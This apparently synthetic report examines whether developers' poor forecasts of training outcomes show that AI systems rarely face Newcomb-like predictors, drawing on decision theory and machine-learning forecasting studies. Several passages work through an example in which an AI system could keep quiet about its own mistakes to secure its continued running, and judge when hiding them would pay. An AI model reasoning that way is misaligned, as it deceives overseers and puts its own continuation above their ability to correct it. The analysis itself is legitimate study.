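# Do Developers' Poor Forecasts of Training Outcomes Show That AI Systems Do Not Face Newcomb-like Predictors?

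## The argument from poor forecasts and the terms it uses

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both, and she keeps the contents of what she takes. Before she chooses, a predictor examines her and predicts her choice. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects her to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects her to take both. She knows that the predictor is usually right.

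Some writers think that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will face Newcomb-like predictors more readily than people do, because developers can copy an AI system, test it and study how it works. A natural objection is that developers are often bad at predicting what training will produce. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what a Newcomb case requires and on what developers are bad at predicting.

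The requirements are stricter than the story suggests. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists thirteen, several of which matter for AI. The chooser has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so her thinking cannot affect their contents. She plays only once, so she has no reputation to build for a later round. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. Nothing she knows about herself gives her reason to think the predictor is more or less likely to be right about her than about anyone else. Without these conditions, she might have an ordinary reason for her choice, and the puzzle would disappear. For instance, if she expected to play again next week, she could leave the $1,000 behind to improve next week's prediction.

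A decision is "Newcomb-like" if its payoff depends on a prediction, copy or model of the agent's choice that the choice itself does not cause. Suppose an overseer decides on Monday whether an AI system will keep running next month, based on whether she expects it to report its own mistakes on Tuesday. Reporting slightly disadvantages the system, and nothing it does on Tuesday can change Monday's decision. If the system has a stake in both avoiding that disadvantage and continuing to run, its decision about reporting is Newcomb-like.

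### What three theories advise

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best results, holding past predictions fixed. A follower of CDT takes both boxes. Let *p* be her probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so she does not need to know how good the predictor is. She also expects, correctly, to leave with about $1,000, since a good predictor will have foreseen this reasoning. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that she chose the best option available given what was already in the boxes.

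Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Someone who follows EDT takes one box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 from taking both. These figures depend on the predictor's accuracy, so EDT's recommendation changes if the accuracy is low enough.

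Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, the agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best consequences wherever that function is run or modelled. An accurate predictor has a model of her decision function, so if the function's output is "one box", the predictor will have predicted "one box". The FDT agent therefore takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees one give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure what the other will show for the same sum. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend FDT in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

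FDT and EDT agree about the boxes for different reasons, but they disagree about the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading, a follower of EDT refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and its presence therefore does not depend on what her decision function yields, whereas a predictor's expectation does. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an imperfect model, or an agent who acts partly at random, weakens the prediction's dependence on the decision function without removing it. A follower of FDT therefore needs to know why a prediction and an act tend to match, as well as that they do.

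None of the three theories is generally accepted. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that FDT gives "insane recommendations" in several cases, including a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Neal defends CDT with an argument that bears on machines. Suppose the predictor works by running a detailed simulation of the chooser's thoughts. While she deliberates, she cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Neal calculates that taking one box is better by $499,500 on causal grounds alone, if each possibility has a probability of one half and a simulated chooser cares what the real one receives. CDT and EDT then give the same advice, so the method of prediction can matter as much as its accuracy.

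### Why a trained model might face a predictor

Developers make a modern AI model by training it, whereas programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. They do not write the weights by hand or individually choose the patterns the weights encode.

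Training produces a model whose weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further. Developers can store the model as a file, copy it and run it on any input they like, which is the main reason for thinking that AI systems may face predictors. Cavalcanti, in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), remarked that there is no mystery in predicting a program, since one need only run another copy on the same inputs. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), add that people can erase an AI agent's memory and inspect its code, and that the agent may be unable to tell a simulated environment from its usual one if the two are similar enough. They grant that this similarity can be hard to achieve. They also say that even a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can be regarded as a program whose output follows from its design,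 its weights, the text it receives and its sampling settings. The sampling settings control how much chance affects its choice of words, so two runs on the same text can differ.

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being perfectly, but he thinks a digital system is different. If its surroundings are digital too, a predictor could run a duplicate in the same surroundings on a faster computer and learn the choice before the original makes it. He cautions that this is no longer the standard problem, which concerns human choosers, and that the right choice for an AI system may not be the right choice for a person.

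The predictor can be something other than a developer, such as an overseer who decides how much freedom to give a system, a test whose result determines whether the system is put into use, or another AI system. An agent can also face a Newcomb-like problem without meeting anything that looks like a predictor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, start from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on and smaller than that world, so copies of the agent can exist elsewhere in it. Two robots that run the same code and have had the same experiences will tend to act alike, and each has to decide whether to reason as though it controlled both.

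### The argument in four steps

Against all this stands the record of AI researchers as forecasters. The argument from that record runs as follows.

1. Experts forecast the outcomes of training poorly.
2. So developers and overseers predict a trained system's choices poorly.
3. A Newcomb-like case needs a reliable predictor.
4. So the decisions of AI systems are rarely Newcomb-like.

No author appears to have published this argument as a whole. Its parts were developed separately, and an author who contributed one part need not accept the rest.

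Studies of forecasting support the first premise. Wen and colleagues, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), recruited 25 human experts and asked which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of tests. In language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They were not asked to predict how any particular model would behave.

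The third premise and the conclusion resemble an older doubt among philosophers, which Neal documents. J. L. Mackie held in 1977 that no conceivable situation has everything that the problem, with its highly accurate predictor, seems meant to include. Arif Ahmed wrote in 2014 that a version with a 90% accurate predictor "never has faced and never will face any real person". José Luis Bermúdez rejected the real-life examples then available, and in 2018 he challenged others to describe one fully and to explain how a rational chooser could come to believe that the predictor is accurate. These doubts concern human choosers, so applying them to AI systems requires a further reason, and developers' poor forecasts seem like a candidate.

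Other writers reject the third premise if "reliable" means close to perfect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it a common misconception that Newcomb-like cases need a perfect predictor. Their example is an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They argue that the agent is already in a Newcomb-like situation if it knows that its programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Soares goes further in the essay *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, where he argues that people put one another in such situations whenever they act on first impressions, tones of voice or habits that reveal what someone is going to do. In his view, the information may be poor, as long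 as it correlates with the eventual act and would have been different if the person had been going to act differently.

Soares allows that many of these everyday cases do not affect anyone's payoff enough to matter. A defender of the argument can therefore say that weak predictors produce Newcomb-like cases only in a sense that does not change what anyone should do. The dispute then depends on how accurate a predictor must be for given stakes, which the word "reliable" in the third premise does not specify. The argument also needs to use one standard of accuracy throughout. If "poorly" in the second premise means "worse than one would like" and "reliable" in the third means "good enough for the prizes at stake", both premises can be true and the conclusion still false.

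### Forecasts and predictions

The other weak point is the word "so" at the start of the second premise. It connects two easily confused activities. A forecast of training is a claim about what a training run or experiment will produce, made before it happens. A prediction of a trained system is a claim about what an existing model will do, made by someone who can run or test it.

A dog breeder is in a similar position. Before a litter is born, she may have little idea whether a given puppy will grow up to bark at the doorbell. The grown dog's owner knows very well, because she has watched the dog hear the bell two hundred times. The owner need not understand breeding, and she would probably do no better than the breeder at guessing about the next litter. She may still be wrong about her own dog in unusual conditions, such as when the bell rings during a thunderstorm.

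AI developers forecast when they decide which training run is worth its cost, and they predict when they test the finished model and decide what to let it do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet the specification they want. This process requires tests to be some guide to what the model does afterwards, but it does not require anyone to foresee the outcome of a given round of training.

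Neal makes a related distinction between two ways of predicting people. A predictor can sort them into categories and rely on how others in the same category have chosen, or it can simulate the individual. To illustrate the first, he imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor with access to church membership lists or library records might reach 80% accuracy without knowing how anyone reasons. The two distinctions are not the same, since someone who tests a model on a hundred similar tasks and expects the same on the next is still relying on past frequencies, though they are that model's own. Someone who forecasts a training run can rely only on the record of other runs and other models, along with whatever theory connects them to the new one.

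Poor forecasts of training outcomes therefore count against predictions of a trained system's behavior only if the same difficulty limits both. Nobody has the weights before a training run. The developer has them afterwards but faces different unknowns, including the exact input the system will receive, how chance will affect its output, and whether it behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Experiments are needed to determine how much these matter.

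The next section starts with the third premise and works out how good a prediction has to be, because nobody can call one too poor without knowing that. Two sections then test the first premise against forecasts of machine learning experiments and forecasts of what training does to a model's behaviour. The report next tests the second premise, first against predictions made by running the trained model, and then against the difference between knowing how often a system does something and knowing what it will do this time. It then returns to the third premise to ask whether the predictor would have acted differently if the system had been going to choose differently. Bargains between people and AI systems depend on the answer. Two further sections test the conclusion, through cases that need no skilled forecaster and through a comparison of what the predictor knows with what the system knows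 about itself.

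## Work out how reliable the predictor must be

The argument's third premise is that a Newcomb-like case needs a reliable predictor. For a follower of EDT, simple algebra gives the required reliability.

Suppose the transparent box holds a small prize worth *s* to the agent, and the opaque box may hold a large prize worth *L*. Let *a* be the probability that the predictor expected one box, given that the agent takes one box. Let *b* be the probability that the predictor expected one box, given that the agent takes both. An agent who takes one box receives *L* with probability *a*. An agent who takes both receives *s* for certain and *L* with probability *b*. Under EDT the two options are worth:

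- one box: *a* × *L*
- both boxes: *b* × *L* + *s*

Taking one box is better when *aL* > *bL* + *s*. Subtracting *bL* from both sides and dividing by *L* gives the condition

*a* − *b* > *s*/*L*.

The difference *a* − *b* is the predictor's sensitivity, written *J*. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to what agents do. Statisticians call it Youden's index, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 to summarize how well a diagnostic test works. Medical writers use "sensitivity" for *a* alone.

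EDT therefore recommends taking one box whenever *J* is greater than *s*/*L*, which is 0.001 with the standard prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time about both kinds of chooser has *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01, so its *J* is 0.98, which is 980 times the threshold.

### The threshold for different stakes

If the predictor is equally accurate about agents who take one box and agents who take both, a single accuracy *R* describes it. Then *a* = *R* and *b* = 1 − *R*, so *J* = 2*R* − 1, and the condition becomes *R* > (1 + *s*/*L*)/2. For the standard prizes, *R* must exceed 0.5005, the figure Neal derives.

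The philosopher David Lewis had already published a version that does not assume equal accuracy, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He averages the predictor's accuracy about people who take both boxes and its accuracy about people who take one. EDT and CDT disagree if this average exceeds (1 + *s*/*L*)/2. The average always equals (1 + *J*)/2, so his condition is equivalent to *J* > *s*/*L*. A predictor can therefore meet it while being much more accurate about one choice than the other. For example, a predictor that is right about everyone who takes both boxes, but about only 20% of those who take one, has an average accuracy of 60% and a *J* of 0.2. Lewis remarks that this is "not a very high standard of reliability", and that even a very poor replica of the chooser could meet it.

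The table gives the threshold for four ratios of the small prize to the large one.

| Small prize ÷ large prize (*s*/*L*) | Example | *J* must exceed | Accuracy must exceed, if equal for both acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| 0.1 | $1 and $10 | 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | $5 and $10 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | $9 and $10 | 0.9 | 95% |

If the small prize is worth as much as the large one, even a perfect predictor is not good enough, because *J* cannot exceed 1. In the examples, every dollar is worth the same, however many one already has. For someone who values a million dollars only a hundred times as much as a thousand, *s*/*L* is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 50.5%.

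Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, simulated the case with prizes of $1 and $10. Their agent chose a probability of taking one box, and a predictor of limited accuracy read that probability before filling the opaque box. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. At exactly 55%, every probability gives the same expected reward. The programmers had given the agent the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether an AI system would discover for itself that it faced a predictor.

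Nate Soares, who helped to develop FDT, gives the same 50.05% figure for the standard prizes. He writes that the predictor need not be especially good, but its action must depend at least slightly on what the agent is going to do. If the predictor would do the same thing in either case, the agent should take both boxes. A predictor can be very accurate without meeting this condition. Soares also uses the condition to argue against hopes of bargaining with AI systems, an argument discussed in a later section.

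### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 AI systems comply with an instruction and 10 do not. An overseer who predicts "comply" for every system is right 99% of the time. However, she predicts "comply" with probability 1 whether or not a system complies, so *J* = 1 − 1 = 0. If she rewards the systems she expects to comply, she rewards all of them, so the reward gives no system a reason to comply, even under EDT.

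Suppose a different overseer is right 60% of the time, both about systems that comply and about systems that refuse. She makes about 400 mistakes among the same 1,000 systems, compared with 10 for her colleague. Yet her *J* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is 200 times the standard threshold. If her reward were worth $1,000,000 to a system and complying cost it $1,000, EDT would value complying at $199,000 more than refusing, after subtracting that cost.

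Accuracy misleads here because it mixes the predictor's skill with the base rate, meaning how common each act is. If a share *q* of systems comply, overall accuracy is

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*),

where *a* and *b* are now the probabilities of predicting "comply" for systems that do and do not comply. When *q* is 0.99, nearly all of the total comes from *a*. A predictor can then score well without being able to recognise a single system that will refuse.

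The same thing happens in less extreme cases. Neal imagines a population in which 80% of people belong to a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group where 55% do. A predictor who expects everyone in the smaller group to take one box, and everyone else to take both, is right about 73.3% of the people who take one box and 89.4% of those who take both. This predictor is right 87% of the time overall and has a *J* of about 0.63. A predictor who expected everyone to take both boxes would be right 85% of the time, with a *J* of 0. The two differ in accuracy by two percentage points, but the first easily passes the standard test and the second could not pass it at any stakes.

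The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a related problem in 1975. He argued that a chooser who knows only that the predictor is highly accurate overall cannot work out what to do, because the predictor's accuracy about each act is still unknown. Neal replies that it is natural to require high accuracy about each act, regardless of how many choosers take each one. This is reasonable when setting a puzzle, but an AI system facing an actual overseer has to estimate how accurate the overseer is about each act.

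That may be hard if one act is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 systems refused, and an overseer had wrongly expected 7 of those 10 to comply, the estimate of *b* would be 0.7, but the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.4 and 0.9. The 990 systems that complied would not narrow this range, so a large test with a high score can still leave *J* very uncertain.

Neal also reviews an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) in which participants received the two probabilities separately. Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The first box held 20 points, and the second held either 250 points or none. They said that 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. These figures imply a *J* of 0.75, far above the 0.08 that the prizes required.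 65% of the participants took only the second box.

The program did not exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar, so Neal does not count this as a true Newcomb problem. But Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the people who took one box and 71% of those who took both, giving a *J* of 0.41. This figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people's responses, but it suggests that fairly crude evidence about a chooser can make a predictor reliable enough.

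### Predictors barely better than chance

A threshold near 50% may not describe what people would do. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would take only one. In any case, a follower of EDT who accepts the calculation at 95% has no obvious reason to abandon it at 51%.

Such low thresholds are hard to test in practice, however. Distinguishing an accuracy of 50.05% from guessing with the usual 95% confidence would take nearly four million predictions. A predictor that gets 50 out of 100 predictions right may therefore still meet the standard threshold, and getting 55 right is weak evidence that it does.

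EDT does not require the agent to settle the matter, because it uses the agent's own degrees of belief. Suppose an AI system thinks there is a 1% chance that its overseer has a *J* of 0.2 and a 99% chance that she is guessing. If its choice tells it nothing about which of these is true, it should use the average *J*, 0.002, which is still twice the standard threshold. Some readers will distrust EDT for letting such a slight suspicion decide what the system does. But if the system also thought there was a 1% chance that the overseer tended to get things backwards to the same degree, the two possibilities would cancel out and EDT would recommend taking the small prize.

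The condition applies to a particular agent only if the predictor's record on others is a guide to how well it will predict her. Neal points out that if a predictor is right about 90% of people, someone might reasonably suspect that she is in the unusual tenth, but if it is right about 99.99%, it is much harder for her to believe that she is in the special 0.01%. He still thinks that a moderately reliable predictor can create a genuine Newcomb problem if the chooser knows nothing that sets her apart. Nozick's demand for near-certainty therefore has some merit because near-certainty reduces this doubt, though the payoffs don't require it.

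### CDT and FDT

A follower of CDT can ignore these thresholds when choosing, even if the prediction is certain to be right. In that case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent who takes one box is certain to receive the million but would still have done better by taking both. Lewis likewise says he would take the thousand no matter how reliable the predictive process was.

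The predictor's quality can still matter to her before the prediction is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that CDT can endorse cultivating a disposition to take one box, because a disposition formed before the prediction can cause the prediction to be favourable. If the predictor works by detecting that disposition, acquiring it raises the probability of winning *L* by *J* and costs *s*. Ignoring the cost of the preparation itself, it is then worthwhile on causal grounds under the same condition as before, *J* > *s*/*L*. Whoever trains an AI system might do this preparation for it.

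For a follower of FDT, *J* alone is not enough, as the smoking lesion problem shows. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000, so *s*/*L* is 0.001, as in Newcomb's problem. The lesion causes cancer 99% of the time, while people without it get cancer 1% of the time. If smoking is good evidence of the lesion, the correlation easily exceeds EDT's threshold, yet FDT still recommends smoking.

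To show the difference, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments. She would eagerly accept a commitment to take one box, taking effect before the prediction, because it makes the million more likely. She would refuse a commitment not to smoke, taking effect before the cancer spread, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving her chance of survival. They call the relation between the prediction and the agent's decision "subjunctive dependence", which they say exists when two physical systems compute the same function. The predictor could compute it with a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper.

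A follower of FDT can therefore use the same inequality, but she has to replace *J* with the amount by which the probability of a favourable prediction would change if her decision function gave a different output. This amount could differ greatly from *J* for a predictor that sorts people by birthplace and height. Such a predictor might have a *J* of 0.63 and contain no model of anyone's reasoning, in which case it would seem to resemble the lesion more than Newcomb's predictor. If an overseer instead runs a copy of an AI system on the same input, nearly all of the measured *J* should count.

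### When the third premise holds

The third premise is therefore false if it means that every Newcomb-like case needs a predictor who is nearly always right. When the stakes are lopsided, EDT recommends taking only one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, and so does FDT if the prediction depends on the agent's decision in the right way.

The premise supports the argument much more strongly when the stakes are close in size. The overseer in the earlier example keeps an AI system running only if she expects it to report its mistakes. If continuing to run is worth a thousand times as much to the system as avoiding the disadvantage of reporting, a *J* just above 0.001 is enough. But if the disadvantage of reporting is nine tenths as large as the benefit of continuing to run, she must be right more than 95% of the time about both honest and dishonest systems. If she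 were right only 90% of the time, the system would do better by keeping quiet on all three theories. Lewis allows that such a case could still be called a version of Newcomb's problem, but he describes it as a "non-problem" because all the theories give the same answer.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example between these extremes, in which programmers predict with 90% accuracy whether their AI system will cooperate with them. If the accuracy is the same for both acts, *J* is 0.8. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains the system the same amount whatever the other side does. At this value of *J*, EDT recommends cooperating as long as that gain is less than 80% of what the programmers' cooperation is worth to the system.

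Anyone who argues from poor forecasts therefore has to state the decision's stakes and show that the predictor's *J* is below the corresponding ratio. A low accuracy score can't show this without the base rate, and a score from a different task can't show it either.

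## See how well experts forecast machine learning experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, language-processing experts scored 48.9%, which is evidence for the argument's first premise. The strength of this evidence depends on what Wen and colleagues asked the experts.

Wen and colleagues built their questions from papers presented at major AI conferences. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and lists the benchmarks, or standard tests, used to compare them. The forecaster names the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. Both methods come from the same paper, which makes the comparison fairer. The researchers left out ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. Students then checked the questions against the original papers in four rounds, and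 the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. This left 1,585 pairs for testing. Another 6,000 pairs served as training data for an AI forecaster.

Wen and colleagues had 25 researchers judge 45 pairs from five topics: long texts, alignment, reasoning, AI agents and efficient models. Five researchers judged the pairs in each topic. About two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and the others had read widely in it. They took nine minutes per judgement on average. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, which is the 48.9% score.

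The best researcher in each topic did better, and together these five people were right 60.0% of the time. But Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same questions, so luck inflates this figure. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the highest score will average about 69%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that a few of the experts had skill.

The experts did not agree with one another much either. An individual's answer matched the majority answer 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would each match their group's majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote is part of the majority.

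An AI forecaster did better than the experts on the same pairs. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on the 6,000 older pairs and let it search for related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), and about 77% of the full test set. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the full set, and other leading models of the time did little better. But these models faced a stricter rule than the experts. Each had to answer every question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

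The trained model's success matters for the first premise because training would not have helped if the outcomes had been random. The descriptions must therefore contain information that the experts failed to use. One likely reason Wen and colleagues found is that people often favoured the more mathematically complex method when it was worse. They also tested the trained model on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, each of which had taken researchers about 100 hours to implement. It was right about 21 of them (63.6%), which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out luck.

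### What 45 answers can show

The experts answered 22 of 45 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 63% for their accuracy. If they are equally accurate whichever method wins, the corresponding interval for *J* is about −0.30 to 0.26. That whole range is below the threshold of 0.5 that applies when the small prize is worth half as much as the large one, but it includes values on both sides of the standard threshold of 0.001, so the experts may or may not pass that one.

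The comparison with the AI forecaster is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. The two scores differ by seven pairs out of 45, and the interval for the AI forecaster's score on these pairs runs from about 50% to 77%.

A larger study could narrow these intervals, but the number of predictions it needs grows quickly as the threshold approaches 50%. Let *d* be the distance between the threshold accuracy and 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at the usual 5% level of significance, a study needs roughly

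(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²

independent predictions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.25 from the variance of a single guess.

| Small prize ÷ large prize | Accuracy to beat | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.05% | about 7.8 million |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | about 78,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | about 780 |
| 0.5 | 75% | about 30 |

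The first figure, 7.8 million predictions, is about twice the "nearly four million" given earlier, because a study of the smaller size would miss a real difference half the time. At nine minutes each, these predictions would take one person about 600 years of full-time work. A study would need about as many predictions to show that people who only guess fall short of the standard threshold.

So if human forecasters' accuracy is close to 50%, no realistic study can show that it is below 50.05%. Someone who uses poor forecasts to argue that a system with lopsided stakes faces no Newcomb-like predictor is therefore assuming that accuracy is below 50.05%. When the stakes are closer in size, a few dozen or a few hundred forecasts can settle the question.

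### Shared mistakes and justified confidence

These calculations assume that the predictions are independent. Experts who have learned the same rules of thumb may make the same mistakes, in which case a thousand answers can provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, found a clear case of this among people who run A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. Dooskin showed 15 practitioners, each with at least two years of experience, both versions from 50 real tests and asked them to pick the winners. They were right 48.5% of the time. The original page had won exactly half of the tests, so this accuracy gives a *J* of −0.03, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.17.

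Unlike the language-processing researchers, the practitioners strongly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of practitioners scored 0.53 on average. Dooskin estimates that the 15 of them supplied about as much information as 1.8 independent people. Their majority vote was right for 24 of the 50 tests, so pooling their answers did not help. Dooskin thinks they shared the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page, and that it was unrelated to what won the tests.

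This evidence is weaker than it looks. It concerns web pages, and it comes from a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, so the company has a reason to report that people predict them badly. Dooskin labels the result exploratory, but an older survey that Dooskin cites found a similar result. More than 200 practitioners tried to forecast eight real tests. They got an average of 2.3 right, and nobody won the prize offered for getting six right.

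The same paper contains a real example of the base-rate problem described in the previous section. In one group of 33 tests, the new version of the page won 31 times, so always backing the new version would have been right 94% of the time, with a *J* of 0. Dooskin's AI judge was right 76% of the time. It backed the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that the old version won.

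The practitioners also did not know which of their forecasts to trust, since even their confident answers were right only 49.3% of the time. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for natural scientists. It used 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts in the relevant subfields, three quarters of whom had doctorates, were right about 20% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 48.9% for language-processing researchers, because many of the questions required a number or a written answer, and guesses at those are almost always wrong.

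The experts also rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The accuracy of the 15 AI models in the study ranged from 14% to 26% and barely varied with the models' own feasibility ratings, but it was higher on questions the experts rated more feasible.

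A forecaster with a low average can therefore still predict some decisions well. Suppose an overseer finds one decision in ten easy to predict and is right about 80% of those, whichever way the system chooses. She guesses on the rest. Her *J* is 0.6 for the easy decisions and 0 for the others, which averages 0.06. That is 60 times the standard threshold, although she is right only 53% of the time overall. A system that knew it faced one of the easy decisions should use a *J* of 0.6.

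We don't know whether AI developers resemble the natural scientists or the web-page practitioners in this respect. Wen and colleagues did not report how confident their experts were.

### How the choice of questions affects the score

A forecaster's score also depends on how closely matched the methods are. Researchers tend to compare a new method with its strongest rivals, so questions drawn from published comparisons probably leave out many that any expert could answer. Wen and colleagues also counted a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. They describe their 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and the AI forecaster that scored 77% on the full test set scored 64% on these pairs, although chance may explain part of the drop.

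When two methods perform almost equally well, even a forecaster who knows the true gap between them can pick the wrong winner. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same method gets a slightly different score each time someone runs it. Suppose the measured gap between two methods varies from one comparison to the next with a standard deviation of one point. A forecaster who knew the true gap exactly would name the measured winner only 60% of the time if that gap were a quarter of a point, but 98% of the time if it were two points.

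Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimated how much of the forecasting error such randomness causes. They asked AI models to forecast the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments, after showing them the earlier experiments in the same project. They measured each error relative to how much the project's scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. By running 24 experiments nine times each, they calculated that a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures. Part of their remaining error therefore comes from randomness that nobody could have predicted, and should not be counted as ignorance.

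Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask people to make these forecasts, but they did recruit 24 human experts to design experiments on the same kinds of problem. They noticed that the strongest experts began by measuring how much repeated runs differed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that difference.

Forecasts look much more accurate when the questions include large effects. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose changes to programs that solve machine learning problems. They asked for half of the changes to raise the program's score and half to lower it, which spread the outcomes more evenly. Five AI models then forecast the effects of 269 changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and the worst was right 69% of the time. All five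 did better when the researchers left out changes that made little difference.

Predicting the size of an effect was harder. Opus 5.5's predictions shared about half their variation with the actual results (*R*² = 0.49), and it underestimated the large changes. Its *R*² also varied by problem, from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. A developer who forecasts well on one kind of task may therefore do badly on another.

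In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pairs, as Wen and colleagues had, but each pair consisted of two programs that AI agents had written for the same task. Over 18,438 pairs, two AI models picked the better program 61.5% and 58.8% of the time. Always picking the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. The models did better when the two programs differed more in complexity. The pairs are not fully independent, since each program appears in many of them, but with so many pairs, luck is unlikely to explain scores this far above 50%.

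At the other extreme, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found one kind of comparison that AI models always got right. They trained a group of models with different versions of the training code. The differences took effect only after the first fifth of the run. Given a description of the code changes, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order. Picking whichever run was ahead after the first fifth gave the right order only 46% of the time.

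Scores on two-way contests range from chance to perfect, depending on the contest, and there is no reason to think the experts' 48.9% is typical of the forecasts developers make at work. These figures also don't show that AI models forecast better than people, since most of the studies gave people and models different questions or did not test people at all.

### What past records add

The language-processing researchers made their forecasts from short descriptions of unfamiliar methods, but a developer planning a training run usually has the results of many earlier runs on similar systems. Several studies from 2026 measured how much such results help, though the forecasters were AI models.

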